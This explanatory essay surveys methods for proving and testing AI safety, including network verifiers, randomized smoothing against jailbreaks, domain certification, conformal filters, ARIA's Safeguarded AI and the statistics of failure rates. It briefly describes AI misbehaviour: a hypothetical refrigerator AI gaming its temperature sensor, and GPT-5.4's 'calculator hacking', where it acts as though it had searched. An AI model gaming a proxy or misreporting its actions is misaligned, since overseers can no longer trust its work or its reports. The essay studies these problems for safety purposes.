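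Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to 2/255 would make the answer wrong. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%.

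The safeNLP problems come closest to the pharmacy's concern. One of the two classifiers was trained on medical queries put to chatbots. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning, converted each into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then had to show that the classifier gives the same verdict everywhere in the box. In 61% of cases it couldn't, because the box contained a counterexample, a point where the verdict differs. Such a point needn't correspond to any sentence a customer could write. A proof also doesn't cover the larger language model that converts sentences into numbers.

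Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. ACT, in tenth place, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. But the designers of those problems had filtered out any with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have escaped notice. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Writing a good verifier has also become much easier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded error, and its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

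Even a correct verifier can mislead if it assumes exact arithmetic, because the computer running the network rounds after each step. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the weights of small networks directly from a plain-language specification. Most of the networks used only small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights, so rounding never affected their results. Two used weights such as 0.01, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated a limit on the rounding error instead. They certified 12 of 15 networks on every input in a stated domain. For a network that checks card numbers, that domain is all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. The certificates no longer hold if an operator switches to 16-bit arithmetic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program would be simpler for a rule like the card check.

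The size of network that verifiers can handle is still growing. Memory is one practical limit, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak use by 34–39% on some networks by storing the weights across two processors, without changing the bounds. But even a 138-million-parameter network is small compared with current language models, and verifiers prove properties of it that concern tiny changes to single images.

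### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, verifiers could not handle networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this problem by proving the robustness of a new classifier built from the network. The new classifier makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

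Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. No change to the photograph smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a fraction *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, so *R* is about 1.16.

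The formula comes from the case where the network changes its answer across a flat boundary at distance *R* from the photograph. A noisy copy then stays on the same side as the photograph with probability Φ(*R*/σ). Setting this equal to *p* and solving for *R* gives the formula. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

The distance *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An ImageNet photograph typically has about 150,000 values. Within a distance of 1.16, an attacker can change one value completely, or every value by 0.003, less than one step on the usual 255-step scale. With a distance limit of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs.

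Smoothing doesn't require knowledge of the network's internal workings, so it works on networks of any size, but it has to estimate *p* by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, the network has to give the same answer for every one of about 690 noisy copies of the input. The certificate is therefore statistical, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes clear, and it applies to the slow smoothed classifier rather than to the original network.

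*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how later researchers trained networks to tolerate the noise better, tuned σ and certified regions of other shapes. It also describes a line of negative results. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models. Because Gaussian noise can't be added to words, the method randomly removes parts of the user's text and combines the model's responses to what is left. On the open model Llama 3, it reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests.

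The certificate covers prompts that differ from a given one in a limited number of places, which is an awkward condition for text because a small edit can change what the right answer is. A slightly altered photograph still shows the same object, so its label should stay the same. But when a customer adds "for my two-year-old" to a question, a safe assistant has to change its answer completely.

### Verifying language models from the inside

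Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, a verifier with only black-box access has to try every prompt up to some length to prove a property for all of them, and the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. They therefore look for a simpler mathematical object that behaves like the model and is easier to analyse. So far their method handles a transformer with one layer.

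A verifier with the weights can instead bound the model's behavior near one prompt, as it would near one photograph. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For instance, they certified that a particular part of the model keeps attending most to the same word when its inputs change slightly. For the version with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per case. Up to 90.9% of cases withstood an attack program, so many of the uncertified ones may well be stable.

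The shifts are applied to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. In Zhang and colleagues' calibration, typical shifts were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a region that small contains no text other than the original prompt. Their results across several layers are not fully proved, because they depend partly on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor.

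### Keeping a model on its subject

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that covers every possible prompt. It leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide estimates how probable a response is as text on that subject, without being given the user's prompt.

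Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the large model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, let *G*(*y*) be the guide's probability for *y*, and let *N* be the number of tokens in *y*. The method, called VALID, works as follows:

1. The large model proposes a response *y*.
2. The software accepts it if *L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), where the operator chooses *k*.
3. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to *T* times, after which the system declines to answer.

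If *L*(*y*|*x*) is above the limit, the software always rejects *y*. If it is below, each of the *T* attempts produces *y* with a probability no higher than the limit. The chance that the system gives response *y* is therefore at most *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). This bound does not depend on the prompt *x*, so it holds even for a prompt that an attacker designed.

Suppose the large model gives every token of a ten-token response a probability of 0.1, and the operator sets *k* = 2 and *T* = 1. If the response is on topic, the guide might give each token 0.05. The ratio is then 2 per token, under the limit of 2² = 4, so the software accepts the response. If the response is about tax fraud, the guide might give each token 0.01. The ratio is then 10 per token, so the software rejects it. The bound on this second response's probability is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, for any prompt.

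Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 184-million-parameter guide. They treated questions on other subjects, such as geography, as forbidden. When they set *k* so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of good medical responses, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic ones. They also tested a stricter requirement, that the bound stay within a fixed limit for every off-topic response in the test set. The score on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, then fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

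These bounds apply to single responses. If there are ten billion ways to write forbidden advice, limiting the probability of each to 10⁻¹⁰ still allows a total probability of 1 that the model gives such advice. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot list the whole forbidden set or sum over it, so they certify a finite sample.

The proof is possible because the guide does not see the prompt, but this also limits what the guide can catch. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that learns to answer "Once a year" to questions about filing, and might then give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. They also expect the guide to confuse similar sentences with opposite meanings, so they claim only to keep a model off certain subjects, not to align it.

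### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, address the truth of an answer more directly. Their method makes an answer less specific until what remains is probably correct. It draws on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a safety margin for the next case. With 99 past questions, the pharmacy could apply it like this:

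1. A program splits each of the assistant's 99 answers into separate claims and gives every claim a confidence score. Pharmacists mark each claim true or false.
2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims when it deletes everything scoring below.
3. It sorts the 99 cut-offs and picks the 90th smallest.
4. In each new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off.

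The new answer has an unknown cut-off of its own. If the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, that cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cut-off the program picked, in which case every remaining claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80–90% on tests of factual questions and mathematics, while keeping most of the original output.

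The condition that questions be "of the same kind" is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new questions together would not change the probabilities. Newer versions of the method also rely on this assumption. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), for example, uses it explicitly in its proof. The assumption fails when an attacker chooses the question. It can also fail without an attacker, such as when users ask in winter about flu medicines that nobody asked about in summer.

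The operator can also break it. In an experiment in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), researchers set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to claims from a different model. The filter was not robust to the change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) identifies a subtler case, in which the questions stay the same but the operator changes the settings for running the model.

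Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over questions, so all the errors could fall on questions about children. Deleting claims can also make an answer more dangerous. If an answer says "Take two tablets up to four times a day. Do not give this dose to a child" and the second claim scores poorly, the filter removes the warning and keeps the dose.

### Proofs that use knowledge of a model's internals

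Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Such an explanation can shorten a proof about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) showed this on small one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all 17 million possible inputs could prove its accuracy. Someone who understands how the network finds the largest number can bound its accuracy with far less computation.

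*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. Researchers turn their explanation of the model into a verifier program, which takes the weights and returns a minimum accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach over a stated distribution of inputs. The procedure doesn't change the model, so the model loses no usefulness. A shorter proof usually gives a looser bound, which means that a verifier that does less computation usually guarantees a lower accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but tends to be loose.

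Gross and colleagues identified an obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every weight, and the remainder looks like noise. This noise mostly cancels out in practice, but a proof has to assume that it all adds up in the worst possible direction. In a deeper network, these worst cases would compound until the bound became uninformative. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

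*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that other groups have since obtained useful bounds for networks that perform modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations. It identifies writing such proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models, and suggests extracting them from crosscoders, tools that automatically pick out features shared across a model's layers. AI may soon do much of the writing, as it did for Vibecheck, but the compounding errors would remain because they limit how good a short proof can be, no matter who writes it.

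### The distance from "harmless"

None of these methods measures harm. Suppose a father asks about his three-year-old's fever and the assistant answers with the usual adult dose of paracetamol. Smoothing could certify that the answer would stay the same if he changed a few words of his question. VALID would let the answer through, since it is ordinary pharmacy language and the guide doesn't receive the child's age. A conformal filter would probably keep it too if its confidence score came from the many adults for whom that dose is correct. A compact proof would need a list of the right answers, which is easy to supply for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving medical advice to strangers.

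The pharmacy could define harmlessness in a way that can be proved by using a second model as a judge. An answer would count as harmful if the judge scored it above 0.5, and ordinary software would discard every such answer. A short proof would then show that no answer that is harmful in this sense reaches a customer, whatever the prompt and however large the main model. However, the judge is a learned filter with its own error rate, and the output of even the tiny sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP changed somewhere in most of the regions where it should have stayed the same.

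## Can a proof cover an AI system's effects on the world?

Dangerous dosing advice from an AI system does harm when someone takes the drug, so a proof that rules out this harm would need to describe what people do with an answer and what the drug then does to them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding descriptions of this kind to proofs about AI. It points to the history of bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak for AI that could do serious harm, because test results hold only while conditions stay the same. For example, a self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, then become less safe because human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

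A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability of injury.
- The verifier works out whether an action meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

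The AI only proposes actions. The verifier uses the world model to bound each action's possible consequences, and the action goes ahead only if those consequences are acceptable. Unlike the pharmacy's order checker, which compares an order with a record, this verifier compares predicted consequences with a limit. The check doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at its proposal, so the AI can be a black box of any size.

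### A refrigerator as a worked example

Suppose the pharmacy lets an AI run its medicine refrigerator, to save money by cooling when electricity is cheap. Every ten minutes, the AI proposes switching the compressor on or off.

The world model comes from measurements. With the compressor off, the temperature rises by 0 to 2 °C in ten minutes, depending on how often the staff open the door. With it on, the temperature falls by 1 to 3 °C. The specification is that the temperature *T* always stays between 2 and 8 °C.

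The verifier then needs only two rules. "Off" could take the temperature as high as *T* + 2, so it is safe when *T* is at most 6. "On" could take it as low as *T* − 3, so it is safe when *T* is at least 5. If the AI proposes "off" at 6.5 °C, the temperature could reach 8.5 °C, so the verifier rejects the proposal and switches the compressor on.

Every temperature between 2 and 8 °C is either at most 6 or at least 5, so at least one choice is always safe. After ten minutes the temperature is still between 2 and 8 °C, so the same argument applies. A refrigerator that starts in this range therefore stays within it, whatever the AI proposes, as long as the measured ranges hold.

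Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low on the scale | High on the scale | The refrigerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 4: a model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics | About 3: a model that experts have fully audited |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 3: a hand-written rule for one limited property |
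| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, reaches level 4 or 5. On the paper's separate scale for world models, the top level, 5, requires no model because the property holds in every possible world. Property A, that no order exceeds the prescribed quantity, comes close to this level because it refers only to the pharmacy's own records.

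### What engineers have built so far

The best evidence that such proofs hold up against attackers comes from conventional software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, announced in August that it had completed the set for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design. Earlier proofs had covered functional correctness and integrity. The new one shows, under a published list of assumptions, that the kernel prevents a program from obtaining information without authorisation. Between 2012 and 2017, the American military research agency DARPA used verified components, including seL4, in real vehicles. One was a helicopter that can carry a crew, and expert attackers could not break into its flight-control software.

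The largest attempt to extend these proofs from programs to AI acting in the world is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The plan was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. Success might persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe. By April 2025 ARIA had nine research teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

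The programme then changed direction twice. It had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI to write models and proofs. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition for this funding and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI was improving faster than he had expected and would probably learn to write models and proofs anyway.

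The second change affected the applications. The programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that a planned second phase for physical systems will not go ahead, although existing projects could run to their scheduled end. ARIA had wanted to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, assuming that developers might not release the riskiest models openly. It now considers that assumption false. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications would now be in cybersecurity, where ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million.

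The physical projects have so far produced groundwork. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and begun working with companies to test its tools. ARIA gives no figure for shortages avoided or failures prevented. Other teams are still developing the mathematics. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, they intend to produce a "dissertation-length definition" of languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates.

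ARIA cancelled the second phase because AI had moved quickly, so the cancellation doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems fail. But it did remove the largest planned test of whether they work.

### Has AI made proofs cheap?

According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year, far too slow for most software. Nearly all the labour went into finding the proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

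AI is unusually useful for writing proofs because a proof-checker rejects a false proof no matter who wrote it, whereas a reader may not notice when a language model invents a fact about paracetamol. The proof also has to cover every case, so a model can't succeed by tailoring its program to a handful of tests.

ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The models had no special training, and today's are much stronger. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a larger example. A team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, into Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed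 file always returns the original.

The zlib theorem is useful, but it doesn't require the program to make files smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people's work shifts to deciding what to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions, and ARIA funds tools that help people examine them.

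AI has clearly reduced the work needed to find a proof once a precise specification exists. By the end of 2027, it should be clearer how much AI has reduced the work needed to secure a whole system. ARIA expects a typical cybersecurity team to have two to four people and work for 10 to 15 months, which is at most about five person-years. Each team has six weeks to build and verify a component. An independent group that can watch the work throughout then spends a week trying to break the component. ARIA includes these attacks because a specification may be incomplete or leave out a route that a real attacker would use.

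Even free proofs would leave the world model and the specification to be justified, and the main objections to guaranteed safe AI concern those.

### Is the world model true?

If somebody props the refrigerator door open on a hot day, the temperature may rise by 3 °C in ten minutes. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this refrigerator.

Engineers can write reliable models of simple machines by hand. For complicated surroundings, they would probably have to learn a model from data, but learned models often lack what a safety argument needs. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To decide whether a car is safe, an engineer also needs to know what happens when visibility drops while the sensors are failing, and in which conditions the model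 stops being reliable. Current learned models usually don't represent those causes and limits explicitly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system with a proof of safety over *n* steps then stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The refrigerator takes 52,560 ten-minute steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the chance of a safe year is at least about 95%. For a 99.9% chance, ε must be about one in 50 million.

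The formula is correct, but using it requires a value for ε. If the pharmacy estimates ε by observation, it needs about three million steps without an error to be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million. That would take 57 years with one refrigerator. A manufacturer with thousands of identical refrigerators could collect the data in days, but the data would cover only the weather and users of those days. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the kind of observational evidence it was supposed to improve on.

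A second defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If the temperature rises faster than the model allows, software can call a pharmacist to move the medicines. The guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition, so critics who object that a real guarantee would need no monitor seem mistaken. The more serious limitation is that a monitor helps only if it can detect a problem in time to act. A refrigerator warms over several minutes and a sensor can follow it, but the pharmacy has no sensor for what happens after a customer reads bad advice.

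Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that AI powerful enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a harmful AI needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the consequences of everything it approves. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form nobody can audit.

Proponents of such proofs have one strong reply, which is their best: every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators and the public can dispute them. This is a good reason to build world models, but an accurate one may still not be available for a given task.

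### People and biology

Human behaviour doesn't follow equations, so the refrigerator proof assumes that staff may open the door at any moment and covers the whole range of results. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, for human behaviour generally. The model lists everything a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to find the action safe in every case.

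It works for the door because the worst the staff can normally do is let in some warm air, but it fails for dosing advice. If the model allows customers to do anything, it includes a customer who reads "take two tablets" and takes twenty, so the verifier must reject that answer and almost every other useful one. If the model assumes that customers follow instructions exactly, the proof doesn't cover the many who don't. A realistic model would need data on how often people misread advice, and the result would be a statistical estimate.

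Biology poses a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that world models could in principle rest on fundamental physics, which is extremely accurate under everyday conditions. They acknowledge that physics isn't enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone don't provide. The calculations are also far from feasible. Pharmacologists learn about drug interactions by measuring them, and no one has derived a drug's recommended dose from physics by proof.

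One of the proposal's examples, DNA synthesis, shows what a proof can and can't cover. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer might order part of a dangerous virus. It is realistic to build a machine that provably refuses every sequence on a fixed list, because comparing sequences is computation. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That would require a model of how molecular structure leads to disease, including for sequences that nobody has made. Until biologists have such a model, a proof can show only that a sequence isn't on the list.

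### What counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harmful advice for chatbots in general is as hard as specifying property B for the pharmacy. A specification could instead forbid advice the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

Engineers usually fall back on a proxy, a measurable substitute such as the maximum dose on a label. Even "between 2 and 8 °C" is a proxy, because the pharmacy wants medicine that still works. A proxy can fail when a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). If the pharmacy rewarded the refrigerator's AI for good temperature readings, the AI might learn to cool the air around the sensor while the insulin on the top shelf got warm. This behaviour would pass verification because every reading would be in range.

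Learning the specification from examples of human preferences doesn't avoid the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most such data fits many different sets of preferences, no matter how much is collected, and that the learned specification is usually impossible to interpret.

Defenders answer that a specification can be deliberately strict and mark off a region that is certainly safe, without capturing everything people value. A railway signal similarly stops trains that would probably have passed without trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system may be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly what makes an image show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear. AI can also help with specifications, for instance by finding cases where two drafts disagree.

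Strict specifications suit machines, which usually have a safe state such as stopped, cold or locked. Advice has no equivalent, because an assistant that declines to answer a parent whose child has swallowed too many tablets may do more harm than one that answers imperfectly. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem in which the people affected should have a say.

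### The device underneath the software

A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs the program as written. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the values in the row beside it, so a program can alter data it has no permission to access.

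The refrigerator has simpler versions of this problem. The thermometer may drift by a degree, or the compressor may jam when the software switches it on, and the insulin would spoil even though the proof still held.

Defenders want to extend the proofs down to the hardware. ARIA's call describes a sequence from the source code through the compiled program and the processor's instructions to its circuits, with each further layer removing a place where an attacker could work. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an older proposal by two of the group, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, for sensors and chips that provably meet their specifications and erase their secret keys if tampered with. Omohundro rightly stresses that engineers would design such devices to be easy to verify, so the difficulty of verifying existing ones is a poor guide. But a proof that a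 device reveals tampering covers only the kinds of tampering its designers have modelled.

ARIA targets what it calls "pure cyber", attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer. This category excludes fraud against employees, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical signals such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide, so even perfect proofs for all software would leave more than half of that cost to other defences.

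### Which domains the evidence supports

The case for proof is strongest for software that keeps programs and data apart. This software interacts mostly with other software, engineers can define the required separation exactly, and verified systems have withstood expert attacks. Much of an AI system is software of this kind, including the part that blocks the pharmacy's assistant from accessing the prescription database.

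Machines with well-understood physics come next. Engineers have written usable models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars. A guarantee based on such a model is useful if someone measures how often the model fails and a backup takes over when it does. Power grids and supply chains may follow, but they involve many people making decisions, and ARIA's projects have not yet published results from daily operation.

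The idea is still a conjecture for open-ended advice. Dalrymple and colleagues list a medical assistant among their examples, with "a model of the human body" as its world model, and present some of their examples as future ambitions. Nobody has a model of the body that could support a proof about an individual patient. The pharmacy can only measure how often its assistant gives dangerous dosing advice by asking it questions and counting the dangerous answers.

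## How much can testing show?

Suppose the pharmacy asks its assistant 10,000 dosing questions, and neither reviewing pharmacist finds a dangerous answer. The assistant may still occasionally give dangerous advice, because a system with a low failure rate can, by chance, answer 10,000 questions safely. The higher the failure rate, the less likely this is.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is dangerous. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* answers in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5% when

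(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* an upper limit with 95% confidence.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. The pharmacy's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, so up to 30 of them could be dangerous. A general chatbot that passed the same test and gives 100 million answers a day could fail up to 30,000 times a day.

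| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed at 100 million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every ten days |

An assistant that only just meets a target of one in a million has a 5% chance of passing the three-million-question test for it. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 28 million. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found a similar problem when they tested classifiers for unequal treatment of two groups. If the true difference was close to the maximum permitted, the audit often ended without a verdict.

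Measuring a low rate takes even more tests than putting an upper bound on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million requires about ten million samples.

Computers can produce millions of answers quickly, but somebody has to judge them. If the two pharmacists each spend a minute on every answer, three million answers will take them a combined 100,000 hours, or about 55 working years. The pharmacy could use another language model as the grader, but if it catches only a fraction *d* of the dangerous answers, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). A grader that misses half of them therefore doubles the limit. Pharmacists would have to measure *d* on answers they already knew to be dangerous.

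### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies similar arithmetic to software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such software may be allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours of operation. A copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

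Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating. A program's failure rate falls as they fix its bugs, and they can fit a curve to the decline. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six rounds of testing and repair. According to the curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

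Another hope was redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will coincide about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible test could establish independence at very low failure rates, since coincident failures might be too rare to appear in a century of testing but still happen far too often to meet the requirement.

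The pharmacy would make this mistake if it multiplied the error rates of its safeguards. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers and a learned filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. Dangerous advice gets through once in 100,000 answers only if the two fail independently. But both were trained on similar text, so the filter may well fail on the same questions as the model, and the pharmacy has to test them together to find the combined rate.

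Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest. Ashmore is somewhat more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), showing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but doubting that this is practical in every case.

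Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and get through test questions faster than customers ask real ones. But this doesn't reduce the number of tests required. To show that a system should fail no more than once a year, a company needs as many failure-free answers as the system gives in three years. That is 3.6 million answers for the pharmacy and about 110 billion for the chatbot that gives 100 million a day.

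### Do the test questions resemble real ones?

The 3/*n* limit applies only to the kind of question tested. If a pharmacist writes 10,000 tidy questions that each give the patient's age and weight, and the system answers them all without a failure, the limit doesn't apply to a customer's question like "how much calpol can he have", which gives neither.

One remedy is to reuse real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts the failures to produce a forecast, which the researchers compare with what happens after release. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases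 of GPT-5 models.

The forecasts were useful but rough. When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the simulated software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, because many rates barely changed.

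Outsiders don't have a company's private chat data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of real failure rates were accurate to within roughly a factor of three on average. For failures involving tool use and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for other failures, because WildChat contains few such conversations.

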